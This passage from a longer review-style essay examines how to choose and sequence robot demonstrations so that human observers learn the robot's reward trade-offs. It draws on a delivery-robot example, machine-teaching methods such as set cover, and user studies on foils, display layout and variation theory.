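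Ngui and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a robot arm should avoid a laptop only when carrying an open cup. A program that received no information about the cup learned the same behavior for open and closed cups. Programs that represented the objects and their properties as a network of relations made almost no errors with the closed cup. In both examples, an observer who sees only one context cannot tell that the exchange rate differs in another.

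### Learned rewards without named features

So far, we have assumed that the features are known. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) points out that weighted-sum rewards require the relevant features to be specified before deployment, which is often unrealistic in changing environments shared with people. It proposes using language feedback to specify them. Naming the features also helps an observer, who can look for a difference in "distance from the stove" more easily than in an unlabeled number.

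Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features and use a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. In one experiment, they added the arm's distance from an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker to the four features that mattered. They gave GPT-5.2 the task description and the full list, and had it select the features a typical person would consider necessary. The method helps only if the relevant feature is already on the list.

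Other rewards are scores that a neural network computes from video or joint positions. The basic inequality still holds for a robot that maximizes such a score, because the path it takes must score at least as high as the one it rejects. But there may be no weights on mud and steps to solve for, and the features inside the network may not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) describes how rewards learned from video can respond to visual distractors instead of what the robot is doing. Its method tries to separate changes that matter to the task from other visual variation. Robots trained with the resulting rewards did better on two sets of simulated tasks than robots trained with other video-based rewards. This is a step toward isolating what matters, but it does not give an observer a list of features to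 compare.

A difference that is small for a network may also be large for a person. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, studied how people customize the signals of a small household robot. They found that gestures expressing fear and excitement can have very similar joint positions. A program that compares joint positions would treat these gestures as nearly identical, although they mean very different things to people.

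Dennler and colleagues therefore learned features from people's choices. Twenty-five people browsed videos, sounds and head movements for the robot, and the program learned to separate the ones they tried out from the ones they ignored. With another 42 people, the resulting features were generally better for learning individual preferences than features learned from the behaviors alone. But the features were lists of 8 to 128 unnamed numbers. Two behaviors that differed in only one number would be a minimal pair for the program, but a person might notice several differences between them, or none.

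A designer can still make a two-setting pair for a robot like this by describing the difference in the observer's terms. For example, they can put a patch of mud on the direct route, extend a wall to lengthen the detour two steps at a time, and record the detour length at which the robot starts crossing the mud. This switching point gives an exchange rate between mud and steps, even if the network represents neither. But the rate may apply only to maps much like the one in the test, and the robot may have responded to the look of the new wall instead of the longer detour. To check, the designer could repaint the wall without moving it. If the robot then changes its route, the wall's appearance explains at least part of the apparent exchange rate.

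## Choosing pairs that reveal a trade-off

A designer who lengthens one wall two steps at a time will soon find the point where the robot changes its route. Choosing among whole maps is harder. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, counted 25,600 possible demonstrations in a version of the delivery task. That is too many to sort through by eye, so researchers calculate which ones to show. Their methods pick single demonstrations or sets, not minimal pairs, but a designer could build a method for minimal pairs mostly from the same components.

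### The weights a demonstration leaves possible

Every demonstration fits some weights and rules out others. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) call the set of weights that make a policy optimal its behavioral equivalence class, and define the same kind of set for a group of demonstrations. Each comparison between the robot's path and a foil gives one inequality, which divides the space of possible weights in two. The weights that satisfy every inequality remain possible.

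How much a demonstration reveals depends partly on where it starts. In Brown and Niekum's example, a robot moves on a grid of six cells, one of them gray. It loses some reward in every cell and more in the gray one. From one starting cell, its path shows only that gray is no better than white, so the two could still be equally bad. From the top right corner, the robot takes a detour to avoid the gray cell. The reward weights consistent with that one path are exactly those that fit the robot's behavior everywhere on the grid.

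A demonstration reveals more when it leaves a smaller set of possible weights. Lee and colleagues measure the set as an area on a sphere, because they require the squares of the weights to add up to 1. With only mud and steps, the sphere becomes a circle and the set becomes an arc. An observer who knows only that steps are bad starts with half the circle, or 180 degrees. If the robot accepts a two-step detour around one patch, 27 degrees remain. If it refuses a four-step detour instead, 166 degrees remain, because the observer cannot tell whether the robot avoids mud at all. Both demonstrations together leave 12.5 degrees, which corresponds to the range of two to four steps per patch. A program that always picks the demonstration with the largest immediate reduction in the set would therefore show the accepted detour first.

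All exchange rates above ten steps per patch share less than six degrees of the circle, so ruling them out has little effect on this measure. That is reasonable on a small map, where a robot that would take ten extra steps to avoid a patch of mud behaves much like one that would take a hundred, but on a large map the two could behave very differently.

### Covering every boundary

In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes proposed a method that directly estimates the size of the set of possible weights. It samples random points from the space of weights, counts how many remain possible after each candidate demonstration, and picks the demonstration that leaves the fewest. Brown and Niekum point out that the estimate becomes unreliable when there are many features. The method also fails when two actions are equally good and the demonstrations show both. The remaining weights then form a set with no volume,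 so the program stops as if it had finished, no matter how much is still uncertain.

Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, works with the boundaries of the set instead. It lists every inequality that the robot's complete policy implies and deletes the redundant ones. For example, if a patch of mud is equivalent to at most four steps, learning that it is equivalent to at most six adds nothing. The method then repeatedly picks the demonstration that supplies the most inequalities still missing, until it has them all.

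This is the set-cover problem, which involves covering a list of items with as few ready-made bundles as possible. Repeatedly picking the bundle that covers the most remaining items is quick but may not give the smallest collection. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) proves a similar result for a learner that copies actions instead of inferring a reward. Finding the smallest teaching set for that learner is as hard as set cover, but the quick method finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

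Brown and Niekum compared the volume method with set cover on 20 random grids with eight features. Even with ten million random points, the volume method chose only about eight examples per grid, each showing a single action. A program that learned from them chose the wrong action in 19 percent of positions. The volume method took nearly three hours per grid, while set cover took about a second. Set cover chose about 17 examples per grid and reduced the errors to below 1 percent.

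If mud and steps are the only features, the possible exchange rates have one lower and one upper boundary. Given maps with a single patch each, set cover would choose a two-step detour that the robot accepts and a four-step detour that it refuses. These contain the same information as the minimal pair with the wall, but the method doesn't require the two maps to be alike. One might have the goal in the north and the other in the south, with mud in different places and irrelevant walls. These differences wouldn't affect a program, but they could easily make a person miss the difference in detour length. Where a map has two patches, the method would choose one long run past both instead of a pair, because that run covers both boundaries.

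Brown and Niekum also considered learners who know that a teacher chose the demonstrations. Such a learner can look for weights under which the robot's behavior is optimal and the demonstrations are a sensible choice. In a simulated ball-sorting task, a program that did this learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a standard program did. Similarly, an observer who saw only the refused four-step detour, and knew a designer had picked it to be informative, might guess that the exchange rate is not far below four. Whether people watching a robot would make that guess is an open question.

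### Observers who reason roughly

Set cover suits a learner that can distinguish the best path from a very slightly worse one. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, expected people to be less exact. They searched 21,216 simulated highway situations for the ones that would best convey the weights a self-driving car uses to trade off its distance from another car against its speed, turning and progress. Many situations don't help with this. For example, on an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one both stay in their lane at the normal speed. When they have to merge next to another car, the aggressive one may speed up and cut in front while the cautious one brakes and merges behind.

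The search stopped after one example for a perfect reasoner, because every other candidate reward would have led to at least a slightly different path. The researchers then tried several models of less exact observers. In the most successful one, the observer rejects a candidate reward only if the path it predicts is physically far enough from the path the car took.

After the researchers excluded people who had not paid attention, 161 participants remained. Each saw the examples chosen for one of the models, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. Participants who saw the examples chosen with the physical-distance model scored significantly better than those who saw the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner. Most of the other models did not do much better than the single example, and showing more examples did not in itself help.

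The researchers then noticed that people who had seen the car use only one of two strategies, such as merging in front of another car, tended to think it always used that one. In situations that called for the other strategy, these people did worse than people who had seen neither. So Huang and colleagues added examples until people had seen both strategies in every type of situation. Their method then did better than eight situations chosen at random (p = 0.049), which it had not clearly done before (p = 0.23). The improved result is only just significant, and might not remain so after correcting for the number of comparisons.

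This partly supports two-setting pairs, because such a pair always shows the robot's behavior on both sides of a switching point. But the two strategies in the study could appear in situations with different speeds, distances and lanes, so the study did not test whether keeping the rest of the situation the same helps.

### Keeping consecutive scenes alike

Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this in 2021. They started with the demonstrations that set cover selected and added easier ones. When several candidates were suitable, their program picked the one that looked most like the previous demonstration, and then the one with the least clutter, such as mud far from the robot's route. They wanted observers to notice which change in the scene had changed the robot's behavior. In their illustration, the robot and the package stay in place, and one added obstacle changes the best path.

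In an online study with 108 people, half saw sequences of scenes that were as similar and uncluttered as the program could make them, and the other half saw scenes that were as dissimilar and cluttered as possible. The first group got 45 percent of the hard tests right and the second got 31 percent, but they did about equally well on easier tests. This is the most direct evidence here for matching the two scenes in a pair, but the program changed similarity and clutter together, so either could have produced the benefit. The comparison group also saw unusually bad sequences rather than ordinary ones. The people who saw similar scenes reported more mental effort and puzzlement, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to the wording of the questions.

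The same paper gives a reason not to select demonstrations by information alone. In a separate study, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per task. Those who saw the most informative ones, chosen by set cover, got 61 percent of the tests right, compared with 67 percent for those who saw the least informative ones. The difference was not significant, but people rated the set-cover demonstrations as less informative. Lee and colleagues suspect that these demonstrations contained too much to take in at once.

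### Foils the observer might expect

Another possible reason is that the calculation used the wrong foils. It makes each foil by changing one of the robot's actions and then letting the robot do as well as it can from there. Suppose the direct route takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud, and the way around takes six steps more. If the robot steps aside at the start, its best option is to step back and cross the mud, for a further penalty of 10, compared with 11 for continuing around. This foil differs from the robot's path only by two wasted steps, so comparing them shows only that steps are penalized.

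An observer who thinks the robot strongly avoids mud would expect it to take the whole six-step detour. If they saw it drive straight through, they would learn that crossing a patch counts for no more than six steps. The calculation misses this because it leaves out that detour. It can also overrate a demonstration by including foils that no observer would think of. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the foil avoids mud at first but crosses it later, which would not be the best path under any weights.

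Their 2022 method generates foils from what the observer might believe:

1. Start with the set of weights that the observer still considers possible, and draw a sample from it.
2. For every candidate demonstration, compute the path that each sampled set of weights would predict. These paths are the foils.
3. Choose the demonstration that would shrink the set of possible weights by the largest factor.
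4. Remove the weights that no longer fit, draw a new sample, and repeat until no demonstration adds anything.

For example, an observer who has seen the robot accept a two-step detour might believe that the robot counts crossing a patch as equal to 2.5, 6 or 20 extra steps. The observer would learn nothing from another two-step detour, because all three beliefs predict that the robot will take it. If the detour is four steps, the two higher values predict that the robot will go around the patch. The robot goes through it instead, so the observer can reject both values.

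The method can also introduce features gradually. In the delivery task, it might first use only demonstrations that reveal nothing about recharging, until no remaining demonstration of this kind would add information about mud and steps. It would then cover recharging and steps, and finally all three features together.

Lee and colleagues tested both ideas on 216 people, four of whom they later excluded as outliers. They divided people into four groups, each of which got one of the two kinds of foil, with or without the gradual introduction. Everyone saw five demonstrations in each of two tasks and seven in the third, then predicted six new paths per task.

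Overall, the new foils made no significant difference. On easy tests, performance fell from 90 percent with the standard foils to 83 percent with the new ones. On hard tests, it rose from 37 to 44 percent (p = 0.048). People shown demonstrations chosen with the new foils also reported more mental effort and watched each one slightly more often. The gain on hard tests matters more here because those tests generally require knowing the exchange rate, but the gain is small and only just significant.

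Introducing features gradually had no detectable effect on test scores or reported effort, perhaps because tasks with only three features left little to simplify. However, one comparison suggests it could help alongside the new foils. People who got the new foils without the gradual introduction scored 75 percent on the easy tests, while the other three groups scored between 88 and 91 percent. Surprising demonstrations may be harder to understand when they involve every feature from the start. All four groups saw similar and uncluttered scenes, so the study provides no further evidence about similarity.

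Foils can also come from mistakes people have made. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) picked the most common wrong path for each test in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. If no single path was common enough, Narayan grouped the paths by the belief that would explain them. For example, two routes through the mud both suggested that people thought a patch was equivalent to less than two steps. One of three groups, which totaled 39 people, then had to explain and correct these wrong paths. Narayan found no significant effect on test scores, effort or how well people remembered the robot's policy a day later, though the study could have detected only a large effect. Choosing foils this way still avoids having to guess what observers believe.

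Other researchers are working on better estimates of those beliefs. The *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) include a method that fits demonstrations to the user's beliefs, but its developers had not yet tested it on people. In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar estimate a user's beliefs from quiz answers.

### Pairs too alike to judge

Structure mapping and variation theory both favor pairs that are alike in most respects. But research on preference learning, in which a robot learns from a person's choices between two trajectories, shows that pairs can be too alike. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car learning how fast its passenger would like it to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The question that best divides the range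 is whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but a person could not tell those speeds apart.

A widely used selection method produces such questions because it looks for pairs where the robot cannot predict the answer. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, prove that two identical trajectories are among the best possible questions by this standard. The robot has no idea which one the person will pick, but it would learn nothing from the answer. They suggest maximizing the expected information gain instead:

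information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's uncertainty when answering

If the trajectories are identical, the robot's uncertainty and the person's are both one bit (the uncertainty of a coin toss), so the gain is zero. If half the plausible rewards clearly favor one trajectory and half clearly favor the other, the robot's uncertainty is still one bit but the person's is close to zero, so the gain is nearly one bit.

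They tested both methods with 15 people in simulated driving and tossing tasks and with 12 people using a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, the older method more often produced pairs that people could not tell apart, and people preferred the behavior the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

These results do not apply directly to someone watching demonstrations, because the robot makes the choice. A person asked to choose between two about equally good trajectories may be unable to decide, but an observer can learn from the robot's choice, which reveals the exchange rate most precisely when the two routes are nearly equal. So there is less reason to avoid near-ties in demonstrations than in preference questions, although a small planning error or a feature the observer has not noticed could reverse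 such a close choice.

Differences that people cannot see are a problem in both cases, but a two-setting pair has an advantage because only the settings need to be alike. At a switching point, a slightly longer wall can send the robot along a completely different route, which is easy to see. Behavior that changes smoothly is harder to show. If a robot arm moves one centimeter farther from a laptop whenever its path gets slightly easier, there is no sudden change to notice, so the designer will have to use settings that are further apart.

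### A narrower range with more mud

A detour on the grid can add only an even number of steps, so with one patch of mud, the closest detours on either side of the delivery robot's true exchange rate are two steps and four. On open ground, a designer could narrow this range by using detours of 2.9 and 3.1 steps' length, but observers would probably not see the difference.

Adding patches can narrow the range, as in the earlier example with three patches. The table extends that calculation to other numbers of patches, where the robot must still cross all of them or go around all of them.

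| Patches | Penalty for crossing | Longest detour the robot prefers | Shortest detour it refuses | Range for one patch, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 to 3.33 |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 14 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | 16 | 2.8 to 3.2 |

Adding a second patch does not help, because a six-step detour would be exactly as bad as crossing the mud, and the robot could do either. In theory, this tie is the most informative case. If the designer showed the robot going both ways on the same map, a perfect reasoner could conclude that one patch is exactly as bad as three steps. A person would be more likely to conclude that the robot is erratic. Four patches produce another tie, at twelve steps, and leave a wider range than three patches do.

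With three patches, as with one, the robot's preferred route is better by a full step's penalty at both detour lengths. The designer has narrowed the range to a third of its width without making the robot's choice any closer.

The drawback is a busier scene. The observer has to count three patches and follow a long detour, and while four extra steps look like twice as many as two, ten may not look very different from eight. The observer also has to divide the extra steps by the number of patches, or at least think of the detour as something the robot gives up for each patch. The pair would also not fit on the four-by-three grid that Narayan used for the delivery task.

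Whether the extra precision is worth it depends on what the robot will encounter. An observer who knows the range from 2.67 to 3.33 can predict every choice involving up to four patches, except ties, and the first uncertain choice involves five. In a town where mud comes in single patches, the simpler pair is already enough to predict every choice, and the busier one could only confuse people.

### A procedure for minimal pairs

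The steps below combine these methods into a way of choosing two-setting pairs. None of these studies used all of them together.

| Step | In the delivery task | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the robot's best path in each setting | Through the mud or around it | Published: Brown and Niekum; Lee and colleagues |
| 2. Compute the best paths under other weights the observer might believe in, and use them as foils | The detour that someone who overrates mud would expect | Published: Lee and colleagues, 2022 |
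| 3. Keep settings where the path and the foil differ in exactly two feature counts | Drop maps where only the detour passes a charging station | Inferred; gradual introduction of features is similar |
| 4. Pair settings that differ in one element and lead to different choices | The same map with a longer wall | Inferred from visual similarity (Lee and colleagues, 2021) and from showing both strategies (Huang and colleagues) |
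| 5. Discard near-ties and differences that people cannot see | Drop the two-patch map with a six-step detour | Published for preference questions (Bıyık and colleagues); inferred for observers |
| 6. Rank the remaining pairs by how narrow a range they leave, then by clutter | Three patches rank above one, if observers can follow them | Published for single demonstrations; inferred for pairs |

Step 4 allows only one change to the map, so the program doesn't have to compare every pair of demonstrations, which would be slow. If each map has a dozen possible changes, such as moving a wall or adding a patch, the program has to check only about 150,000 pairs, rather than the roughly 328 million that 25,600 demonstrations make.

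Step 3 differs from a rule that Bıyık and colleagues tried in simulation to make preference questions easier to interpret. Their rule favors pairs in which one feature differs much more than all the others, which makes the difference easy to describe. To reveal an exchange rate between two features, the rule would have to favor large differences in both and penalize a large difference in any third feature.

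Step 5 needs a threshold, and theory does not supply one. If a designer required the robot's route to be better by at least the penalty for two steps, the pair with three patches would fail, while the pairs with two and four patches would pass even though they leave wider ranges. The designer could instead show pairs to a few people and ask what changed. The designer should then drop any pair whose difference those people cannot describe, even if it ranks first on information.

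The ranking in step 6 should also stop favoring pairs for precision that the observer will never use. A designer could list the settings the robot is likely to encounter, find the pairs that leave no doubt about its choices in those settings, and use the least cluttered pair.

A two-reward pair needs a different search. Booth and colleagues describe a method by Amitai and Amir that runs two policies in parallel and finds situations where they choose different actions. Earlier methods picked interesting moments for each policy separately, so people compared scenes that had little in common. For two delivery robots, the method would search for maps where the detour per patch falls between their exchange rates. Booth and colleagues also criticize studies that asked people to compare trajectories with different starting points and endings. A designer can avoid this by giving both robots the same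 start and goal.

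## Arranging pairs into a lesson

Even a well-chosen pair can fail if the observer forgets the first route before the second appears, or has not yet noticed that the map contains mud. After picking the pairs, a designer therefore still has to decide how to lay out the two examples in each pair and which pair to show first.

### A shared start and a shared end

The inequality that bounds the penalty for mud compares two complete routes between the same two points. Suppose a designer trims two runs to six steps each. In one clip, the robot drives through the mud and reaches the goal. In the other, it goes around and is still two steps short when the clip stops. Because the clips are the same length, the second robot seems to have avoided the mud without taking any extra steps. Different starting points cause the same problem, because a robot that starts two steps nearer the goal can go around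 the mud and still reach it in six steps.

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares two agents (programs that play a game or drive a simulated car), always from the same starting point. One agent plays while the comparison program checks at every step what the other would do. When the two would act differently, each carries on alone for a fixed number of steps, and then the first agent resumes from the point where they disagreed. Afterward the agents swap roles, because the agent in control determines which situations come up. The viewer sees both agents on one screen.

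A shared end matters less to them, and their program tends to avoid it because it ranks disagreements by how much the two final positions differ in value, according to both agents' estimates. This makes sense for finding the better agent, since a disagreement over which side to overtake on matters little if both cars end up in the same place.

For a trade-off, the same rule would discard the best examples. Two delivery robots with different exchange rates may take different routes to the same goal. Once both arrive, their last positions are equally good, so the disagreement scores zero, even though the observer needs to see how the routes differ. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) borrows Amitai and Amir's method and records, among other things, the state each agent reaches after the fork. That record misses the same difference unless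 someone also counts the mud and steps along the way. A designer who wants to show an exchange rate should therefore run both examples to the goal and rank them by their feature counts.

Some pairs of demonstrations cannot end the same way. A car that merges in front of another car finishes in a different place from one that merges behind it, and the pair is meant to show that difference. Two clips of equal length are then a reasonable substitute, since the observer can at least see how far each car got in the same time.

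### One screen or two viewings

Amitai and Amir tested their display on 74 people, using agents that play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. All three agents played decently, but one scored about twice as much as the others. Some people saw pairs of agents disagreeing on one screen, while the rest saw a separate video of each agent's most important moments. People who saw the disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons. Some people who saw the separate videos thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

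A second study is closer to the robot's situation, because its agents differed in what their rewards favored. Forty-five people watched simulated cars on a highway and judged, for example, which of two cars gave more priority to keeping its distance. Participants did significantly better with the shared screen than with separate videos in only one comparison. Amitai and Amir attribute that advantage mostly to chance, because every separate clip of the car that kept its distance happened to show it in the lane the other car favored. On one question, participants did slightly worse with the shared screen, though not significantly. In some of the shared-screen clips, a car whose reward favored distance had an empty lane ahead, so it drove fast and looked inconsiderate. The car had no trade-off to make in those clips, so no layout could have shown one.

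Neither study isolates the effect of layout, because the two groups of videos also showed different moments. The studies support finding situations where two agents differ and showing both agents in those situations. They didn't measure how much of the benefit would remain if people saw the same two runs one after the other.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, did show runs one after the other. Five people taught a robot arm to handle groceries, partly by watching its proposed movements in turn and clicking on the first one that was better than its favorite. They also corrected the arm by hand, and took about five and a half minutes per task. Jain and colleagues suggest that showing the top movements simultaneously could save time. Booth and colleagues read this as an admission that people had to memorize the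 movements, but the reason Jain and colleagues give is time. It is still likely that memory suffers, since a person comparing the third movement with the first has to remember the first. (In the paper itself, readers get a figure with three paths for an egg carton drawn over each other in different colors, which is much easier to compare.)

Letting people replay demonstrations may not make up for limited memory. Lee and colleagues allowed it for this purpose in their 2022 study, but people watched each demonstration only about 1.2 times on average. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping the comparison on the screen. They criticize two studies of physical corrections for showing the robot's path beside the desired one only at the beginning, so that people had to recall the comparison later. The same advice would apply after a correction. An observer who has just told a robot to give less weight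 to avoiding mud would find it easier to judge the result if the old route stayed on the map while the robot drove the new one.

Which layout works best probably depends on the kind of pair:

| Pair | Layout | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foil: a route the robot took and one it rejected | Both routes drawn on one map, with the foil clearly marked | Everything except the route is identical |
| Two-reward: two robots on the same map | Both robots moving at once, in different colors | The observer sees them part and sees which arrives first |
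| Two-setting: one robot on two maps | Maps side by side, at the same scale and the same way up | The observer has to see the wall that differs as well as the routes |

This table is an inference from structure mapping and from the displays that Booth and colleagues describe. One of those displays overlays semitransparent pictures of several settings, a method that could also show a wall that appears on only one map. Drawn routes lose information about time. This hardly matters for the delivery robot, because the observer can count its steps, but a cautious car and a hasty car can leave identical lines on the same road.

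A newcomer might do better watching the first run alone, then watching the second play beside the first run's route, which stays on the screen. In the algebra experiments, students who knew neither method learned less when they had to compare two solutions than when they saw them one at a time.

### A sequence that nobody had followed

Booth and colleagues propose an order for showing people a robot's behavior. It begins with repetition, in which the robot acts several times in the same setting with nothing changed. Contrast, generalization and fusion follow. In their version, fusion means that everything varies, as it would in the real world. They checked 35 earlier works on human-robot teaching and found that none followed this sequence.

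Booth and colleagues chose the 35 works mostly from leading conferences, favoring papers that were topical or had at least about 50 citations, and left out work on robots that tutor people. Each work had to be about summarizing a robot's policy, changing people's beliefs about a robot, or teaching a robot through feedback, preferences or corrections. They classified each work by what stayed fixed and what varied in its examples. Among six works on preferences, they classified four as contrast, because people compared the behavior of different policies, and two as generalization, because the same policy produced both clips. They classified most of the studies of feedback as fusion, because the robot's policy and the situations it was in both kept changing as people trained it.

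None of the works followed the sequence, which is unsurprising because Booth and colleagues report that the field had not consulted these theories before. This leaves open whether following the sequence would help, but some of the works contain hints. In a study by Dragan and Srinivasa, people who watched a robot arm reach for different goals became better at predicting its movements, but improved less than the researchers had expected. Booth and colleagues suggest that people might have learned more if they had first seen what other policies would do. Sequeira and Gervasio, who varied everything at once, had trouble finding the right amount of variation. Too much left people confused about what an agent could do, and too little led them to over- or underestimate its abilities.

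In MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots*, Booth said she planned to rebuild some of the experiments to see whether the theories improved learning. Such a test would need to compare the full sequence with the same examples in another order. The experiments on Cantonese are the closest to this test. Learners did better when tones and syllables varied separately before they varied together. But those experiments tested when to combine two aspects, not whether contrast has to come before generalization.

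### Whether repetition belongs to the theory

The repetition step is missing from most accounts of variation theory. Marton and Pang (2006) list four patterns, and repetition is not among them. Leung (2012) lists the same four in a paper on mathematics teaching, as do Marton, Runesson and Tsui in a 2004 text quoted by the online course provider FutureLearn. In their 2013 paper on the auction game, Marton and Pang describe no separate stage in which everything stays constant. Booth and colleagues may have added the step themselves or taken it from a later book by Marton, which they cite.

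Repeating a demonstration fits variation theory rather badly. If people notice an aspect only when it varies, a robot that drives the same route three times on the same map gives them nothing to notice. Repetition also reveals nothing about the robot's weights if the robot always takes the best route.

Repetition may still be useful in practice, because it lets people get used to the display and shows them whether the robot is consistent. The noisy robot described earlier takes the better of two routes 73 percent of the time when their scores differ by 1, as they do on both the short-wall map and the long-wall map. It would therefore go around the mud on the first map and through it on the second in only about 53 percent of pairs. In the other 47 percent, a single showing would mislead the observer or leave them with no contrast. A designer with a robot like this should show several runs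 on each map or say how often the robot took each route.

Booth and colleagues cite as evidence for repetition a study by Alexandrova and colleagues, in which people taught a robot and then corrected it through a visual interface. People benefited most from the visualizations and from being able to watch the robot's actions repeatedly. But they had both advantages together, so it's unclear how much the repetition contributed.

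### When to change the surroundings

In the auction game, children learned more when the goods stayed the same. Two older experiments that Booth and colleagues cite seem to support more variation. Paas and van Merriënboer (1994) found that students who studied more varied examples of geometry problems did better on new problems, and with less effort. Quilici and Mayer (1996) gave students one or three examples of statistics word problems, whose superficial details either varied or stayed the same. Students did best with several examples that varied in these details but shared the same underlying structure. The benefit was greatest for those who knew the least mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that varying superficial details helps only advanced learners.

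The results are compatible if varied surroundings both show learners that the surroundings don't matter and give them more to look at. A student who sees a word problem about typists may well think that the typists determine which statistical method to use. Seeing several stories that call for the same method corrects that mistake. In the auction game, the more common mistake was to overlook supply, and new goods in every round gave the children one more thing to look at instead. Students with several written examples can also usually go back to the first one, whereas each round of the auction ended within three minutes.

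Someone who has watched a delivery robot on only one map may conclude that it goes around mud when it is near the goal. Someone shown a new map every time may never notice that the length of the detour matters. The second mistake is more serious at the start, because an observer who has not noticed the detour cannot learn how long a detour the robot will take to avoid mud, and so has nothing to apply to other maps. Lee and colleagues' 2021 study found better results with similar scenes, which also suggests keeping the surroundings constant at first.

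Once observers can say what made the robot change its route, the designer should move the start, the goal and the mud, and add walls that don't affect the route. People who train a visual skill on one unvarying pattern often improve only on that pattern, and varying an irrelevant feature can help the skill carry over to new ones. The designer can also start mixing trade-offs at this point. If ten maps in a row are about mud, observers can get them all right without looking for a charging station, much as the learners who heard one Cantonese tone at a time could do their exercise without listening to the tone. When maps about mud alternate with maps about recharging, observers have to work out which trade-off each map presents, as they would with a robot in the street.

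Some observers will be ready for a change of surroundings sooner than others. Slowing down helped the overwhelmed algebra students, so a designer whose observers are struggling might try slowing down before simplifying the maps.

### A lesson in mud, charging and steps

The delivery robot's full reward gives −3 for a patch of mud, +3.5 for recharging and −1 for each step. Lee and colleagues introduce these features gradually, and the table turns that sequence into pairs. On every map, the direct route takes six steps, and the robot can choose only between the routes described.

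| Stage | Maps | What the robot does | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mud and steps | One patch on the direct route; the way around adds 2 steps, then 4 | Goes around, then through | A patch costs between 2 and 4 steps |
| 2. Recharging and steps | No mud; passing a charging station adds 2 steps, then 4 | Recharges, then doesn't | A recharge is worth between 2 and 4 steps |
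| 3. New maps | The same choices, with everything in different places | The same as before | The rates belong to the robot, not to one map |
| 4. All three | One patch; the way around adds 4 steps, first without a charging station on it and then with one | Goes through, then around | Avoiding mud and recharging can together justify a detour that neither would justify alone |
| 5. All three, longer detour | As in stage 4 with the station, but the way around adds 6 steps | Goes around | Avoiding a patch and recharging are together worth at least 6 steps |
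| 6. Mud and recharging | A clean route and a muddy one of equal length; only the muddy one passes a station | Takes the muddy route | A recharge is worth at least as much as avoiding a patch |

The weights determine the robot's choices. In stage 2, the direct route scores −6. A detour that adds two steps and passes the station scores −8 + 3.5 = −4.5, so the robot takes it. If the detour adds four steps instead, it scores −10 + 3.5 = −6.5, so the robot takes the direct route and doesn't recharge.

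Stage 4 reuses a map from stage 1 and adds a charging station to the longer route. In an earlier example, a station like this spoiled a pair meant to show only the effect of mud. Here the station is the only difference, and the observer already knows roughly what it is worth.

Lee and colleagues' version of this order did not significantly improve test scores in 2022, so the longer version may not either. It is also unclear whether stage 3 should wait until the observer has seen both trade-offs. Booth and colleagues apply their sequence to each aspect in turn, which suggests showing mud on new maps before introducing the charging station. A designer could do both if the observers are patient.

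Booth and colleagues' definition of contrast would also require an earlier stage in the lesson, in which two robots with different weights face the same map. This stage may be worth adding for observers who assume that all delivery robots treat mud the same way.

### What separate pairs leave out

After stage 3, an observer may have learned everything the pairs can teach and still be unable to predict the robot's behavior in stage 6. Avoiding a patch is worth somewhere between two and four steps to the robot, and so is a recharge, but the pairs so far don't show which matters more. If the robot has to cross a patch to reach a charging station, the observer can only guess whether it will do so or take an equally long clean route.

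Two exact exchange rates would determine the third, but the pairs give only ranges, and adding ranges produces a wider one. Avoiding a mud patch and recharging could together be worth four to eight steps, and the six-step detour in stage 5 falls in the middle of that range. Plotted against each other, the possible values for mud and recharging form a square, with each side running from two steps to four. The robot's choice in stage 5 rules out half of the square, and its choice in stage 6 rules out half of what remains.

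Narrower ranges from separate pairs would help only partly. The designer can narrow the range for mud by using a row of three patches. But if the robot can recharge only once per run, the designer can't repeat recharging in the same way, and on a grid the value of recharging will stay between two and four steps until the comparison includes another feature.

People may also learn a simpler rule than the one the designer has in mind. In the first three stages, the robot accepts every two-step detour and refuses every four-step one, so the rule "it never goes four steps out of its way" fits every demonstration. The rule first fails in stage 4, when the robot takes a four-step detour past the charging station, and this should surprise an observer who had learned it.

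Separate pairs also cannot show whether the robot's reasons add together. The robot might care about recharging only when it isn't carrying a package, or it might consider mud first and use everything else only to break ties. Suppose it had gone through the mud in stage 4 despite the station. Avoiding the patch and recharging are each worth at least two steps, so under a weighted sum the detour would be at least as good as going through the mud. Unless the two routes tied or the planner made a mistake, the observer would have to drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum.

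In Marton's version of fusion, only the critical aspects vary together. Stages 4 to 6 follow this version, since a designer can keep the layouts similar while changing the detour, the mud and the station. Booth and colleagues' version also varies the surroundings. That version would make a sensible final test but a poor first encounter with a combined choice, because an observer who predicted wrongly could not tell whether they had misjudged the combination or misread the map.

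### Questions between the pairs

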